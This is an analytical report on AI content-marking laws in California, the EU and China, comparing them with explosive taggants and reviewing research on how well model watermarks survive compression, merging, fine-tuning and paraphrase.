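In the year that AB 3211 failed, California enacted a milder bill, SB 942 by Senator Josh Becker, which created the California AI Transparency Act. The act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and applies to providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool, let users add a visible label, and embed a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure contains the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, so the act requires model attribution as well as origin detection. It does not require providers to mark text.

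The chairs of the European group on marking called the two sets of rules aligned, in a statement included in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The rules are broadly aligned for companies that run image generators on their own servers, but not for released model weights.

Wicks returned to hosting platforms with AB 853, which amended Becker's act in 2025. From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative system that does not place the required disclosures. The act defines a hosting platform as a site that offers a system's source code or model weights for download. Hugging Face and GitHub clearly qualify. The technology blog The Build points out that the definition has no minimum size, so it also covers a project's release page or a university's mirror. The rule resembles a ban on dealers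 stocking untagged dynamite. Such a ban works even when the manufacturer is abroad, because the state can still regulate the dealer.

At first this ban would have affected few models, because only providers with more than a million monthly users had to place disclosures. The Build estimated that there were perhaps a dozen such providers. SB 1000, another bill by Becker, removed the threshold when it became law on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, defines a covered provider as anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. SB 1000 does not amend the ban on hosting, but the disclosure duty on which the ban depends now binds far more people. On The Build's reading, a hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned version of the image generator Stable Diffusion in a public repository is a covered provider. From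 January, the site may not knowingly offer that model unless the model places disclosures.

SB 1000 also made compliance easier in some respects. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label. They may also direct users to another organisation's verification tool instead of running their own, which matters a good deal to that hobbyist.

The ban does not appear to affect models that produce only text, because the act requires disclosures in images, video and audio but not in text. Hugging Face could therefore keep offering gpt-oss-120b unmarked.

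The rule is harder to apply to image models. A fixed set of weights might carry its developer's name and a version number, but it cannot contain the time a future image will be made or an identifier unique to that image. The software that runs the model has to add those details, and a downloader can use different software. A platform would therefore have to decide whether a model "places" disclosures if only the accompanying code adds them. SB 1000 relieves providers of any duty to monitor their licensees, but AB 853's one-sentence rule has no similar exemption for platforms. The Build predicts that platforms will filter uploads, block Californian visitors or make uploaders attest that their models comply, rather than assess each model carefully.

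### The reasons for SB 1000

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) sets out the supporters' case. Becker argued that people find it increasingly hard to tell human content from machine content, which makes disinformation, harassment and fraud easier. He also had technical reasons for rewriting his own act. Visible labels can lead people to assume that unlabelled content is authentic, and AB 853 requires large online platforms to read provenance data only when it follows recognised standards, so a mark in a private format might never reach the viewer.

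The committee's analysis links some of the harm directly to open models. It reports that people have used them to build websites and apps that turn photographs of clothed women and girls into realistic nudes, and that such sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. It also describes a Hong Kong company that lost $25.6 million after a video call in which everyone except the victim was fake. In Slovakia, fake recordings of a leading candidate spread online a few days before the 2023 election, which he lost.

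These examples do not support marking equally. A hidden mark might have helped a social network recognise the Slovak recordings and warn its users. It would do much less for a girl whose classmates share a fake nude, because she already knows it is fake, and the picture humiliates her whether or not anyone believes it. Learning who made it would help her more, but the act does not try to establish that.

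The bill passed the Senate by 33 votes to 1, and in mid-June the committee recorded no opposition. The Transparency Coalition and the Center for AI and Digital Policy supported it. TechNet and Disability Rights California, among others, offered support if the legislature amended it. The public dispute over open source began later that month.

### The dispute over licences

The dispute was about what a developer must do when someone else strips the disclosures from its model. The legislature changed its answer twice.

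| Version | What the developer must tell licensees | What it must do about a known breach | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 | A contract term requires them to keep the system able to place disclosures | Revoke the licence | Stop using the system |
| SB 1000, summer 2026 draft | Licence terms require compliance and allow termination | Terminate an identifiable licensee's authorisation within 72 hours | Stop using or offering the system, including copies and modified versions |
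| SB 1000 as enacted | A notice sets out their obligations under the act | Within 72 hours, either terminate the authorisation or send a notice of the breach | Within 96 hours of a notice, restore compliance or stop using and offering the system, and report which |

GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, a developer of image models, objected to the summer draft. GitHub argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that developers can build on each other's work because they know nobody will withdraw permission. It said a duty to revoke licences would undermine that confidence throughout the software supply chain. The coalition also considered the duty unnecessary, because the act already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy systems. It recommended following the EU Code, under which a notice in the documentation is enough.

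The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, disagreed. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, called the act good policy and accused the coalition of misrepresenting how licences work. Permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add terms, so a developer could add one about disclosures. The GPL, the best-known licence that requires modified versions to stay free, terminates for anyone who violates it. It also forbids distribution by anyone who cannot meet both its terms and their other legal obligations. In any case, Kühn wrote, none of the widely used AI systems is free software.

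WITNESS, which helps people record and preserve video evidence, endorsed this analysis in its *Statement of Support for SB 1000 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2026). In its experience, provenance information mostly disappears after generation, when a licensee strips it or an intermediary reprocesses the file. It argued that once the system is out of the developer's control, only terminating the licence can stop such a licensee. If only some AI content carried marks, the public would learn that marks are not a reliable signal.

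Kühn shows that a free licence can end, but this does not fully answer the coalition. The GPL ends when somebody breaks its terms, whereas the summer draft would have ended a licence because somebody had broken a Californian statute. A new licence term can protect future releases, but it cannot be added to copies that people already hold under the old terms. His claim about free software fits the hosted services he discusses, such as GitHub's Copilot, better than it fits downloadable models. Black Forest Labs, for example, has released the weights of its image model FLUX.1 schnell under the permissive Apache licence, though Kühn might still deny that weights alone make a system free software.

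The coalition had a better point about people whom the act already covers, and removing the user threshold strengthened it. Anyone who removes the marking from a model and publishes the result is now a covered provider with their own duties. The exception is a firm, such as an advertising agency, that removes the marking and uses the model internally. Its version is not publicly accessible, so the act applies to it only as a licensee. WITNESS was therefore right that removing the licensing clause altogether would leave a gap.

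The enacted version keeps the clause but no longer requires the developer to revoke the license. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes it as a process of notice, remediation and reporting. If the licensee fails to report back, or reports that it has neither fixed the system nor stopped using it, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General. The initial notice resembles the European approach that the coalition had recommended, but the EU Code's provision for open source has no equivalent to the later steps.

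All of this applies only when the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system. The developers of popular open-weight models rarely know who has a copy, and the act does not require them to find out. According to The Build, even the stricter summer draft would have required almost nothing of people who publish weights under permissive licences. The process could be effective against a company that openly offers a stripped model under its own name, but it will seldom affect a private user.

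### "Technically feasible"

Both laws allow for the limits of technology, but Article 50(2) does so only for how well the marking must work, while SB 1000 does so for the whole duty. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their output, using a technical solution that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", considering the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. SB 1000 requires a provider, "to the extent it is technically feasible", to include a disclosure that meets several criteria, including being "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with".

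The Build gives two ways to apply this to open weights. Users can strip a mark from weights they hold, so no disclosure can be extraordinarily difficult to remove, and either the feasibility clause cancels the duty for open weights or publishing them in California is illegal. A third reading seems more natural, because "to the extent" suggests a matter of degree. A developer would have to do whatever is possible, such as releasing an image model with software that adds a disclosure by default, and would not be liable merely because a determined user can delete it. The text does not settle the question, and a small developer has little means of finding out which reading a court would adopt.

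Making a disclosure permanent is difficult even for a company that runs its own model. WITNESS pointed out that Content Credentials, the most widely used form of signed provenance metadata, are tied to the exact bytes of a file, so cropping a picture or converting it to another format breaks the link. WITNESS therefore asked the legislature to require a system that makes such an edit to issue a new disclosure linked to the original. The enacted text does not include this amendment.

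A feasibility clause also lets the duty grow without another vote. If researchers develop a watermark that survives fine-tuning, developers of open-weight models might have to adopt it. California has no formal procedure, like the one OTA suggested for taggants, for deciding when a technique is ready. The developer judges first and learns whether it was right only if a public prosecutor sues. In Europe, signatories to the Code may rely on their own documented tests, subject to review by the authorities, until recognised benchmarks exist.

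This arrangement gives developers mixed incentives. They are among the people best placed to invent a durable mark, but those who release weights would face a heavier duty if they succeeded.

### China's labels and the identity of the user

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require online services to put visible labels on several kinds of generated content and to add a hidden label to the file's metadata. The hidden label marks the content as synthetic and includes the service provider's name or code and a reference number, so it allows both origin detection and attribution to a service. App stores must check how apps handle labelling. The Measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so. The main duties fall on services, so they do not clearly apply to a developer that only publishes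 weights.

The Chinese rules come closest to requiring that content be traceable to a person. A service may provide content without the visible label if a user asks for it and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, but the service must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, already require services to verify their users' real identities. An investigator with an unlabelled video and the service's cooperation might therefore trace it to a single verified account, a narrower result than a taggant could give.

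The European and Californian rules avoid linking marks to people. Signatories to the EU Code may log their systems' output as an extra aid to detection, but Bontcheva and colleagues state that this creates no general commitment to log or retain prompts or users' interactions. In California, a verification tool may not reveal personal information it finds in a file unless the person concerned expressly consents. Providers also may not require more personal information for access to their systems than the act strictly requires. These limits make investigations harder for the police, but they also protect people such as satirists and dissidents, whom a government could otherwise trace through the same records.

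China's method depends on users reaching the model through a service, and people who download weights can run the model without one. To make open weights traceable to a person, a law would at least have to require hosting platforms to verify and record the identity of everyone who downloads a model. AB 853 requires platforms to consider what a model does, but it does not require them to record downloaders.

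## Does the mark survive use?

How durable a mark must be under the European and Californian laws depends on what is technically feasible. Engineers tested the durability of taggants in the late 1970s by blowing up tagged explosives and counting the chips left over. Researchers test marks in models by altering the marked weights, generating text and counting how many passages a detector still recognises.

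### Blast tests on taggants

The planned dose of 3M's chips was 0.05% by weight, or about a tenth of a gram in a half-pound stick of dynamite. The Aerospace Corporation judged from a statistical analysis that an investigator should aim to recover 20 chips.

Aerospace ran most of its tests in a steel-walled chamber four feet across, which made survival look worse than it was. OTA explains that all but the weakest explosives drove the chips into the steel hard enough to shatter or flatten them. When Aerospace fired small charges on a large concrete pad or in a bunker, many hundreds of chips survived, even from Power Primer, the most powerful of the standard commercial explosives. Storing the explosive for up to six months beforehand did not affect survival.

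Survival fell sharply as charges grew. A 25-pound charge of Power Primer contains fifty times as many chips as a half-pound stick, but Aerospace recovered only 26 chips after one 25-pound test, though rain also made collection harder. Heat is a likely reason, because the plastic decomposes at about 400 °C and the chips in a larger charge presumably stay in hot gas for longer.

More powerful explosives are also hotter. Boosters detonate at 180 to 200 kilobars, compared with 135 for Power Primer, and Aerospace calculated that they would heat the chips past their temperature limit. Even on a concrete pad, Aerospace recovered fewer than two chips per pound of booster. It then pressed chips and polyethylene into pellets a quarter of an inch wide, and about 65 chips survived the detonation of a one-pound booster. Too few tests followed to show whether investigators could find the chips after a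 real bombing. This was a serious gap because, according to OTA, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms planned to tag boosters and detonators instead of the blasting agents they set off.

Enclosing the explosive in a pipe also destroys chips. Aerospace recovered more than 1,000 chips from loose sticks of one low-energy dynamite but only scores when it fired the same dynamite inside a pipe. That was apparently the only test of a high explosive in a pipe bomb. Black powder is gentler, and hundreds of chips survived in pipe bombs filled with it.

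### Conflicting results in the field

Finding chips in wreckage is harder than finding them on a clean concrete floor. Between 1977 and 1979 the bureau demonstrated taggants by bombing cars, houses and open ground. Its teams found hundreds of chips at one house but only three at the last car, where they stopped searching after the third.

The sheriff's office of Summit County, Ohio, took part in 14 similar tests without help from Aerospace or the bureau's laboratory, and did much worse. Once, 20 men searched in daylight for an hour and a half and found nothing. In the last tests, six men found three chips after searching for three hours in the dark. A laboratory then went through 60 pounds of debris from each car and found five more.

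Hardly anyone had documented these exercises properly, so nobody could tell whether the chips had been destroyed or overlooked. OTA therefore planned its own tests. In September 1979, it had five vehicles blown up at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, with about two pounds of tagged dynamite in each. Two OTA analysts chose the explosives and told nobody else which ones. An "amateur" team with five minutes' instruction searched each vehicle for an hour with ultraviolet lamps and magnetic brooms, and collected debris. A trained team from the bureau then searched for about three hours. Finally, the bureau's laboratory separated the chips from the debris and read their codes.

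| Position of the bomb | Power of the dynamite | Chips recovered | Laboratory time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the driver's seat | Low | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Under the driver's seat | Medium | 23 | 0.5 hours |
| Under the driver's seat | High | 21 | 1.5 hours |
| Under the driver's seat, with a petrol fire that firefighters put out | Low | 23 | 3 hours |
| Between a pickup's engine and its cab | High | 26 | 4 hours, after 5 hours of working out the procedure |

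The laboratory recorded how long it took to find more than 20 chips, so the hours are more informative than the counts. Fire and confinement slowed the work because they left smaller chip fragments. The power of the dynamite made little difference. In three of the five tests, the debris the amateurs collected was enough.

About 25 people searched the scene for a combined 35 hours without spotting a chip by eye. The chips were tiny, and the soil may have been unusually rich in magnetic grains and material that glows naturally under ultraviolet light, which would have defeated both of the design's search aids. OTA considered the bureau's practice of searching by eye worse than useless, because investigators who saw nothing might give up without collecting debris. It thought the laboratory could be simple enough to fit in a truck.

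Even there, the codes were not always easy to read. The colour of the red layer varied, and 3M's own experts had trouble with some chips. The pickup's debris also contained chips from a training exercise, probably brought in on a dirty recovery kit. The bureau still identified all the explosives correctly, though in two tests it could only narrow the answer to two Hercules products because the company had given both the same code.

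These results largely explain the earlier contradictions. Most of the successful car tests had involved a trained laboratory, and most of the failures had not. But the sample was only five vehicles on bare earth, and none of the bombs was large, enclosed in a pipe or made from ANFO. OTA concluded only that chips would "probably survive most bomb detonations under most conditions". The National Research Council's 1998 summary of that study made a stronger claim, that the chips had been shown to survive typical illegal bombings.

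Reading taggants appears to require a laboratory. In Switzerland, forensic scientists separate the chips from residue and read them under a microscope. They recovered taggants in 63 of the 254 bombings between 1984 and 1994, according to the National Research Council. These figures don't give a survival rate, because some of the other bombs may have contained no tagged explosive.

### How a detector reads marked text

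A legible taggant chip carries the whole code. A text watermark has no equivalent unit, because every word in a marked text could also have appeared in an unmarked one. The detector has to look for a slight excess of certain words over a whole passage. A widely used scheme works as follows:

1. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the preceding token determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. The favoured share is γ (gamma), often a quarter or a half.
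2. The generating software slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.
3. Someone with the key and a suspect text recreates the split at every position and counts the favoured tokens. Call this count g, out of T tokens in all.
4. In unmarked text, g should be about γT, with a typical random variation (the standard deviation) of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detector measures how far the count exceeds this expectation:

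z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector counts 120, z = 20/7.07 = 2.83, which unmarked text reaches in roughly one passage in 430. If it counts 106, z = 0.85, which unmarked text reaches about one time in five, so that count is very weak evidence of a mark.

The detector's owner has to choose a threshold. In this example, a threshold of about z = 2.33, or 117 favoured tokens, wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages, while a threshold of 112 wrongly flags 5%. Researchers fix this false positive rate and then report the detection rate, which is the share of marked passages that exceed the threshold. Many of the durability figures below use the 5% setting, which is acceptable for comparing methods but far too lax for accusing anyone.

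A weak watermark is easier to detect in a longer text because, if the proportion of favoured tokens stays the same, z grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The weak signal of 106 in 200, or 53%, would produce a z of about 2.3 in a text of 1,500 tokens. A weakened watermark might therefore be detectable in a long report but not in an email. If fine-tuning has brought the proportion back to 50%, however, a longer text will not make the watermark detectable.

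### Putting the mark into the weights

Downloaders can leave out the software that raises the favoured tokens' scores, so a model-level watermark has to make the model itself score those tokens higher. Researchers have found several ways to do this.

The best-known method is imitation, in which the developer takes a model with the watermarking software attached, the teacher, and trains a second copy, the student, to behave like it. Gloaguen and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the student trains on text generated by the teacher. In the other, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which gives it much more information at each step. Afterwards the student favours the same tokens as the teacher without any extra software, and the original detector still works.

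Changing some of the weights directly takes less compute. GaussMark, for example, adds random noise to a chosen set of weights, and its detector checks whether a text fits that noise. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters only the output layer, which multiplies the model's internal state by a matrix, U, to give every token a score. It replaces U with U + ΔW, where ΔW is a product of three smaller operations. The first rearranges internal states so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The second uses the resulting position to choose among a fixed set of lists of favoured tokens, and the third raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen list. Because a matrix cannot switch cleanly between lists, several can be partly active at once.

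OpenStamp's detector measures how much more probable a text is under the marked model than under the original, by averaging the logarithm of the probability ratio across tokens. On unmodified models, it detects at least 99% of marked text at a 1% false positive rate. But the developer must keep the original output layer secret, so the method cannot mark a model whose weights are already public. The typical score of unmarked text also depends on who or what wrote it, so the score, unlike z, has no fixed error rate.

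A different weakness of imitation is that the student copies the mark imperfectly. In *OpenMarkX*, a student picked favoured tokens less often than its teacher did. A detector scored the teacher's marked text above unmarked text 99% of the time, but the student's only 84% of the time, because the student had partly learned the pattern.

OpenMark, the method introduced with that platform, trains the generator and detector together to avoid this mismatch. A small network selects which tokens to favour based on the preceding ten words. The language model learns to follow the network, while the network shifts towards preferences that the model can learn easily. On its own, this process would produce no watermark, since that is the easiest thing to imitate, so the training also penalises the network if its preferences are too weak or if it always favours the same tokens. The developer releases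 the language model and keeps the network as the detector.

OpenMark also trains the model to keep its signal through later changes. It estimates which small shift in the weights would weaken the signal most and makes the model less sensitive to that shift.

Before any modification, OpenMark's detector recognised 92% of marked passages at a 1% false positive rate. In *OpenMarkX*'s test of three separately marked models, each detector flagged 91% to 92% of its own model's output and about 1% or less of the others'. The watermark can therefore identify a particular release, much as a taggant code identifies a maker.

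### What compression, merging and fine-tuning do

Blasters use dynamite unaltered, but people who download models often change them first. Gloaguen and colleagues identified the most common changes from the literature and popular models on Hugging Face, then tested whether marks in Meta's Llama 2 7B survived them. Quantisation, one of these changes, compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. The table gives detection rates for 200-token passages at a 5% false positive rate.

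| Change to the model | Imitated watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning of half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps | 75% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
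| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Each figure comes from only 100 passages, so differences of a few points mean little, but it is clear that quantisation and pruning barely affect the watermark. Both techniques are designed to keep the smaller model as close as possible to the full one, which also preserves the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues found the same with OpenStamp, which detectors still recognised essentially every time after quantisation to 8 or 4 bits. This helps traceability, because many people run a compressed copy and change nothing else.

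The merging figure is probably too pessimistic for everyday use. Gloaguen and colleagues blended the marked model with its own unmarked original, which the public would not normally have. They point out that people usually merge relatives of the same release, and if that release was marked, every model in the blend descends from a marked one. Fine-tuning may still have weakened the mark in each model before the merge. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) tried to build a sturdier version of the imitated watermark. Its test models included versions of a marked Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for mathematics, German and French.

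Fine-tuning damages the mark most, even when no one intends to remove it. Ordinary text contains favoured tokens only at the rate expected by chance, so each round of training on it pulls the model back towards normal word choice. *OpenMarkX* supports this explanation with an experiment in which fine-tuning a marked model on ordinary text made its output hard to detect, while fine-tuning it on marked text preserved the signal.

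The fine-tuning method also matters. Many people use LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After 2,500 steps of LoRA, Gloaguen and colleagues still detected the imitated watermark 99% of the time when the training data was mathematics, but 52% of the time when it was web text.

Gloaguen and colleagues measured these averages on continuations of news-like text, even when they had fine-tuned the model on mathematics. When they tested it on mathematics instead, the watermark was considerably weaker. Bakshi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned marked models to follow instructions, a routine step in turning a raw model into an assistant. At a 1% false positive rate, they still detected OpenStamp in every news passage from the tuned Llama 2. In the model's answers to instructions, they detected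 it 70% of the time, and an imitated watermark only 9% of the time.

A watermark therefore fades fastest in the kind of text the model was fine-tuned to write, which is also the kind investigators are most likely to have. A swindler who fine-tuned a model on a bank's letters would leave the watermark weaker in his forged letters than in news stories, which he had no reason to generate.

### Whether newer designs last longer

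OpenMark improves on earlier methods. *OpenMarkX* compares it with three imitated watermarks on Llama 3 8B, again using passages of 200 tokens. The columns for earlier methods show the best result among the three.

| Change to the model | OpenMark, 5% false positives | Best earlier method, 5% | OpenMark, 1% false positives | Best earlier method, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
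| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning on code, 1,500 steps | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, OpenMark's detector finds only 37% of marked passages, compared with 23% for the best earlier method, at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked passages. At the stricter setting, it finds only one in six. At the 5% setting, OpenMark's lead is largest after merging and fine-tuning. After quantisation or pruning, the lead is at most a few percentage points, and with one 8-bit quantisation method an older watermark did slightly better.

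Detection rates from different papers are hard to compare. Gloaguen and colleagues still detected an imitated watermark 75% of the time after 500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, whereas the rate for the best watermark in *OpenMarkX* had dropped to 48% after 300. The two teams used different base models and training settings, and the amount of data in a step can vary. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard got still lower rates after 500 steps, but they tested much shorter passages. Fine-tuning did far more harm than compression in all of these tests, but none of them provides a number that a legislator could write into a rule.

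A watermark might survive fine-tuning better if developers add it earlier and train it in for longer. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on a model with GPT-2's small, old architecture. They used about 9 billion tokens of training text, compared with about 40 million in the usual imitation procedure. In one version they trained a new model from scratch, so that it had never learned from unmarked text. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, they detected the watermark in 96% of that model's passages, compared with 66% for the usual procedure. On web text the gain was much smaller, from 73% to 79%.

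This is the most hopeful result for anyone who wants durable marks, because a large developer could include the watermark in training it has to do anyway, while a downloader cannot easily repeat months of training. No one knows whether the benefit holds for models thousands of times larger. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that the method is expensive and that prolonged fine-tuning can still defeat the watermark.

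For now, the first premise holds for text from unmodified and compressed models, but not reliably for text from fine-tuned ones. A regulator applying a feasibility clause could reasonably expect a text watermark to survive quantisation, but not 1,500 steps of fine-tuning.

### Edited and short texts

People edit a model's output as well as the model itself. Bakshi and colleagues tested how well OpenStamp survives this by having another language model paraphrase marked passages. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected the mark in 91% of the paraphrased passages from Llama 2 and 79% of those from Mistral 7B. The design should help because the tokens it favours depend on the meaning of the preceding text, which a paraphrase mostly preserves. With an imitated watermark, the detection rate was only about 60% for both models.

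OpenMark did much worse in a comparable test. *OpenMarkX* reports a detection rate of 32% after a single rewrite by the model Qwen3.5 9B, against 25% for an imitated watermark. The two teams used different rewriting set-ups, which probably explains much of the gap between their results, since the imitated watermarks also scored far lower in the second test. A light edit by a human would keep more of the original words than either of these rewrites.

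Short texts are less of a problem than one might expect from the formula, provided that nobody has altered the model. OpenMark's detector identified 93.5% of 100-token passages from the model Granite 4.2 3B at a 1% false positive rate, using a threshold set for that length. A strong signal can be detected in few tokens, so length matters most after fine-tuning has weakened it.

### Images, audio and other output

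California's disclosure rules cover images, video and audio but not text, whereas all the durability measurements above are for text. *OpenMarkX* includes one demonstration with an image generator, which builds a picture from a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small visual pattern. A watermark can favour some of these tokens just as it favours some words. The detector recognised 90% of marked images at a 1% false positive rate, but the test used an unaltered model and did not measure the effect of fine-tuning.

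The platform's other demonstrations also used unaltered models. Detectors recognised 86% of a medical model's written answers about images and 82% of the final answers from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps. The agent's watermark covered only the final answer, so it would not show which model took the earlier actions. None of the demonstrations covered audio.

So lawmakers have imposed the strictest duties on the kinds of output for which there is the least evidence that marks built into a model's weights last. The laws do not strictly depend on such marks, because a company that runs its own image generator can add a watermark after the picture is finished. But when an image model is downloaded, the user decides whether to add one.

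### Marks that stay in the model

A developer can also hide a mark in the weights that never shows in the output. *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for companies that install models on customers' devices. The developer picks 50 rows from the table that turns tokens into numbers. It adjusts them so that reordering their entries with a secret key, then multiplying them by a quantity computed from elsewhere in the model, gives a result close to zero. To check a suspect model, the developer repeats the calculation and sees whether the true key gives a result closer to zero for each row than random keys do.

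The detector accepts the model if at least 30 of the 50 rows pass. If later changes leave each row with an 80% chance of passing, and the rows behave independently, the detector succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. If the chance falls to 60%, the success rate drops to about 56%. Detection can therefore stay reliable through a good deal of damage and then fail quite suddenly.

Guo and colleagues report that a mark stored as a hidden numerical relationship withstood fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation on three models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. None of the text watermarks did as well. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning directly trains a model's choice of words, which carries a text watermark, but need not disturb a hidden numerical relationship.

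The scheme can also give each customer's copy its own key, which resembles a taggant's batch code more closely than a single mark on a public release does. However, a developer would have to prepare a separate copy for every recipient, and an investigator would need the suspect model's weights to read the mark.

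## Does a recovered mark lead to a person?

A taggant chip that survives the blast carries a colour sequence, which someone must look up to trace the explosive. According to NIOSH's *Study Of The Use Of Taggants For Explosives Identification* (1977), written to prepare for a national programme, tracing would rely on the distribution records that companies would keep of each coded batch. A mark in an AI model needs similar records before it can lead to a person.

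### From the factory to the last legal purchaser

The length of the list depends on how often the trade splits a batch. OTA found that an American manufacturer might sell a whole day's production to one mine or construction company, so the list for that batch would have one name. Other batches went to distributors, who sold portions to shops, quarries and building sites or used the explosive themselves as blasting contractors. The distributors' customers were added to the list, and so were the customers of any shop that resold the explosive. OTA put the worst case at about a hundred names and expected most lists to be much shorter.

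The pilot programme's coded batches weighed 12,000 to 26,000 pounds, and between 2 and 68 businesses or people had made, handled or used each one. The batch with 68 had gone from the manufacturer to 3 primary distributors, then to 21 secondary and 43 tertiary distribution points. Larger batches reached only slightly more businesses or people. The list of those who had made, handled or used one pilot batch included James McFillin, a prime suspect in a fatal Maryland bombing.

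American law already required many of the records needed for tracing. According to ATF, the bureau behind the pilot programme, licensed dealers had to record the type and quantity of explosive in each sale, the date and the date-shift code. The bureau used these records and the marks on packaging to carry out 240 traces in 1995, which the National Research Council describes as traces of recovered, stolen or abandoned explosives. The figure doesn't measure how many culprits were identified, but it shows that the records could support regular tracing when investigators had a legible code.

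In Switzerland, the code survived the blast, but the records were poorer. Swiss police told visitors from ATF in 1996 and 1997 that taggants always led to the manufacturer and the time of manufacture, but not always to the distributors or last legal purchasers. One code could cover more than 50 products, sold to as many as 300 distributors and users. Dealers had to record the date of a sale and the customer's name and address, but not the product or the quantity. Small-scale users, who could buy up to 25 kilograms in three months, kept no records at all. The police therefore relied on other evidence, such as packaging or an unusual detonator, to narrow the search.

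### How the coding changes the list

The cheapest coding scheme OTA compared gave each manufacturer one code per product per year. Investigators could then tell what the explosive was and roughly how old, but the list of possible purchasers would be too long to use because it would include everyone who had bought that product that year. OTA's main plan used a new code for every shift. The bureau preferred a new code for every 10,000 to 20,000 pounds, which would shorten the list further wherever a shift produced more than that.

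Suppose a factory works 250 shifts a year and sells each shift's output to ten customers. Investigators would have ten customers to check if the code changed every shift, but up to 2,500 if it changed once a year. The number would be lower if the same customers reordered. If the manufacturer also used one code for all its products, as in Switzerland, the list would include buyers of its other products too. ATF thought taggants would be effective in the much larger American market only if manufacturers changed codes frequently, which would make the records far more cumbersome than Swiss ones.

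Gunpowder is harder to code because manufacturers blend several batches and rework any that miss the specification. They do this because people who load their own ammunition can adjust only the amount of powder, so every tin of a brand has to perform alike. Adding chips before blending would leave several codes in one tin, while adding them during blending would mean that reworking a faulty lot spread its code to other lots. One factory could have put faulty lots into ready-made ammunition, which the Senate bill did not cover, but another reworked so much powder that it might have needed an extra mixing stage. OTA's plan included a special code for reworked explosives, so that investigators would know to ignore the other codes.

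Even a cleanly coded lot of gunpowder would produce a long list of buyers. Powder passed through master distributors, distributors and shops to customers who might buy a single pound, so a 2,000-pound batch could reach more than a thousand people. OTA argued that detectives could still use such a list. A serious bombing was unlikely to involve only one pound, so they could set aside people who had bought only that much. If the bomb contained powder from several lots, they could look for a name that appeared on more than one list. Detectives already tried to trace the clocks that bombers used as timers, although thousands of people might own the same model and no one had a list of the buyers.

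### Where theft ends the trail

The last legal purchaser may have nothing to do with the bombing. According to federal figures in OTA's study, about 36,000 pounds of cap-sensitive explosives were stolen in 1977 and 44,000 in 1978. ATF reported that about 52% of explosives thefts between 1978 and 1995 were from users who had bought within their own state. These buyers needed no federal licence, so federal inspectors had no right to check how they stored the explosives.

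When the explosive was stolen, the trace leads only to the owner it was stolen from. That can still help, because a theft report gives detectives a place and a date, and an unreported loss may point to an employee who has been taking a few sticks at a time. A buyer who used a false name leaves similar clues, and a shop assistant may remember the sale. But detectives need other evidence to identify the bomber. Swiss officials told ATF that taggants had helped to build cases but had never directly identified a perpetrator.

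### One mark for every copy of a model

A developer that releases one set of weights has in effect made a single batch, because every copy carries the same mark. To trace a copy to a person, investigators would also need a record of who received the weights.

A hosting platform's download log could show which account or internet address downloaded the files, and when. For gpt-oss-120b, the log would have 3 million or more entries a month. Many would presumably be repeat or automated downloads, but there would still be far too many people for detectives to visit them all.

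| Mark | Who matches it | Length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Code for one batch of high explosive | Buyers of that batch | 1 to about 100 names |
| Swiss six-month code | Buyers of anything one manufacturer made in that period | Up to 300 distributors and users |
| Code for a 2,000-pound batch of gunpowder | Customers of many shops | More than 1,000 names |
| Common mark on gpt-oss-120b | Everyone with a copy | More than 3 million downloads a month |
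| Separate mark on each copy | The first recipient of that copy | 1 name |

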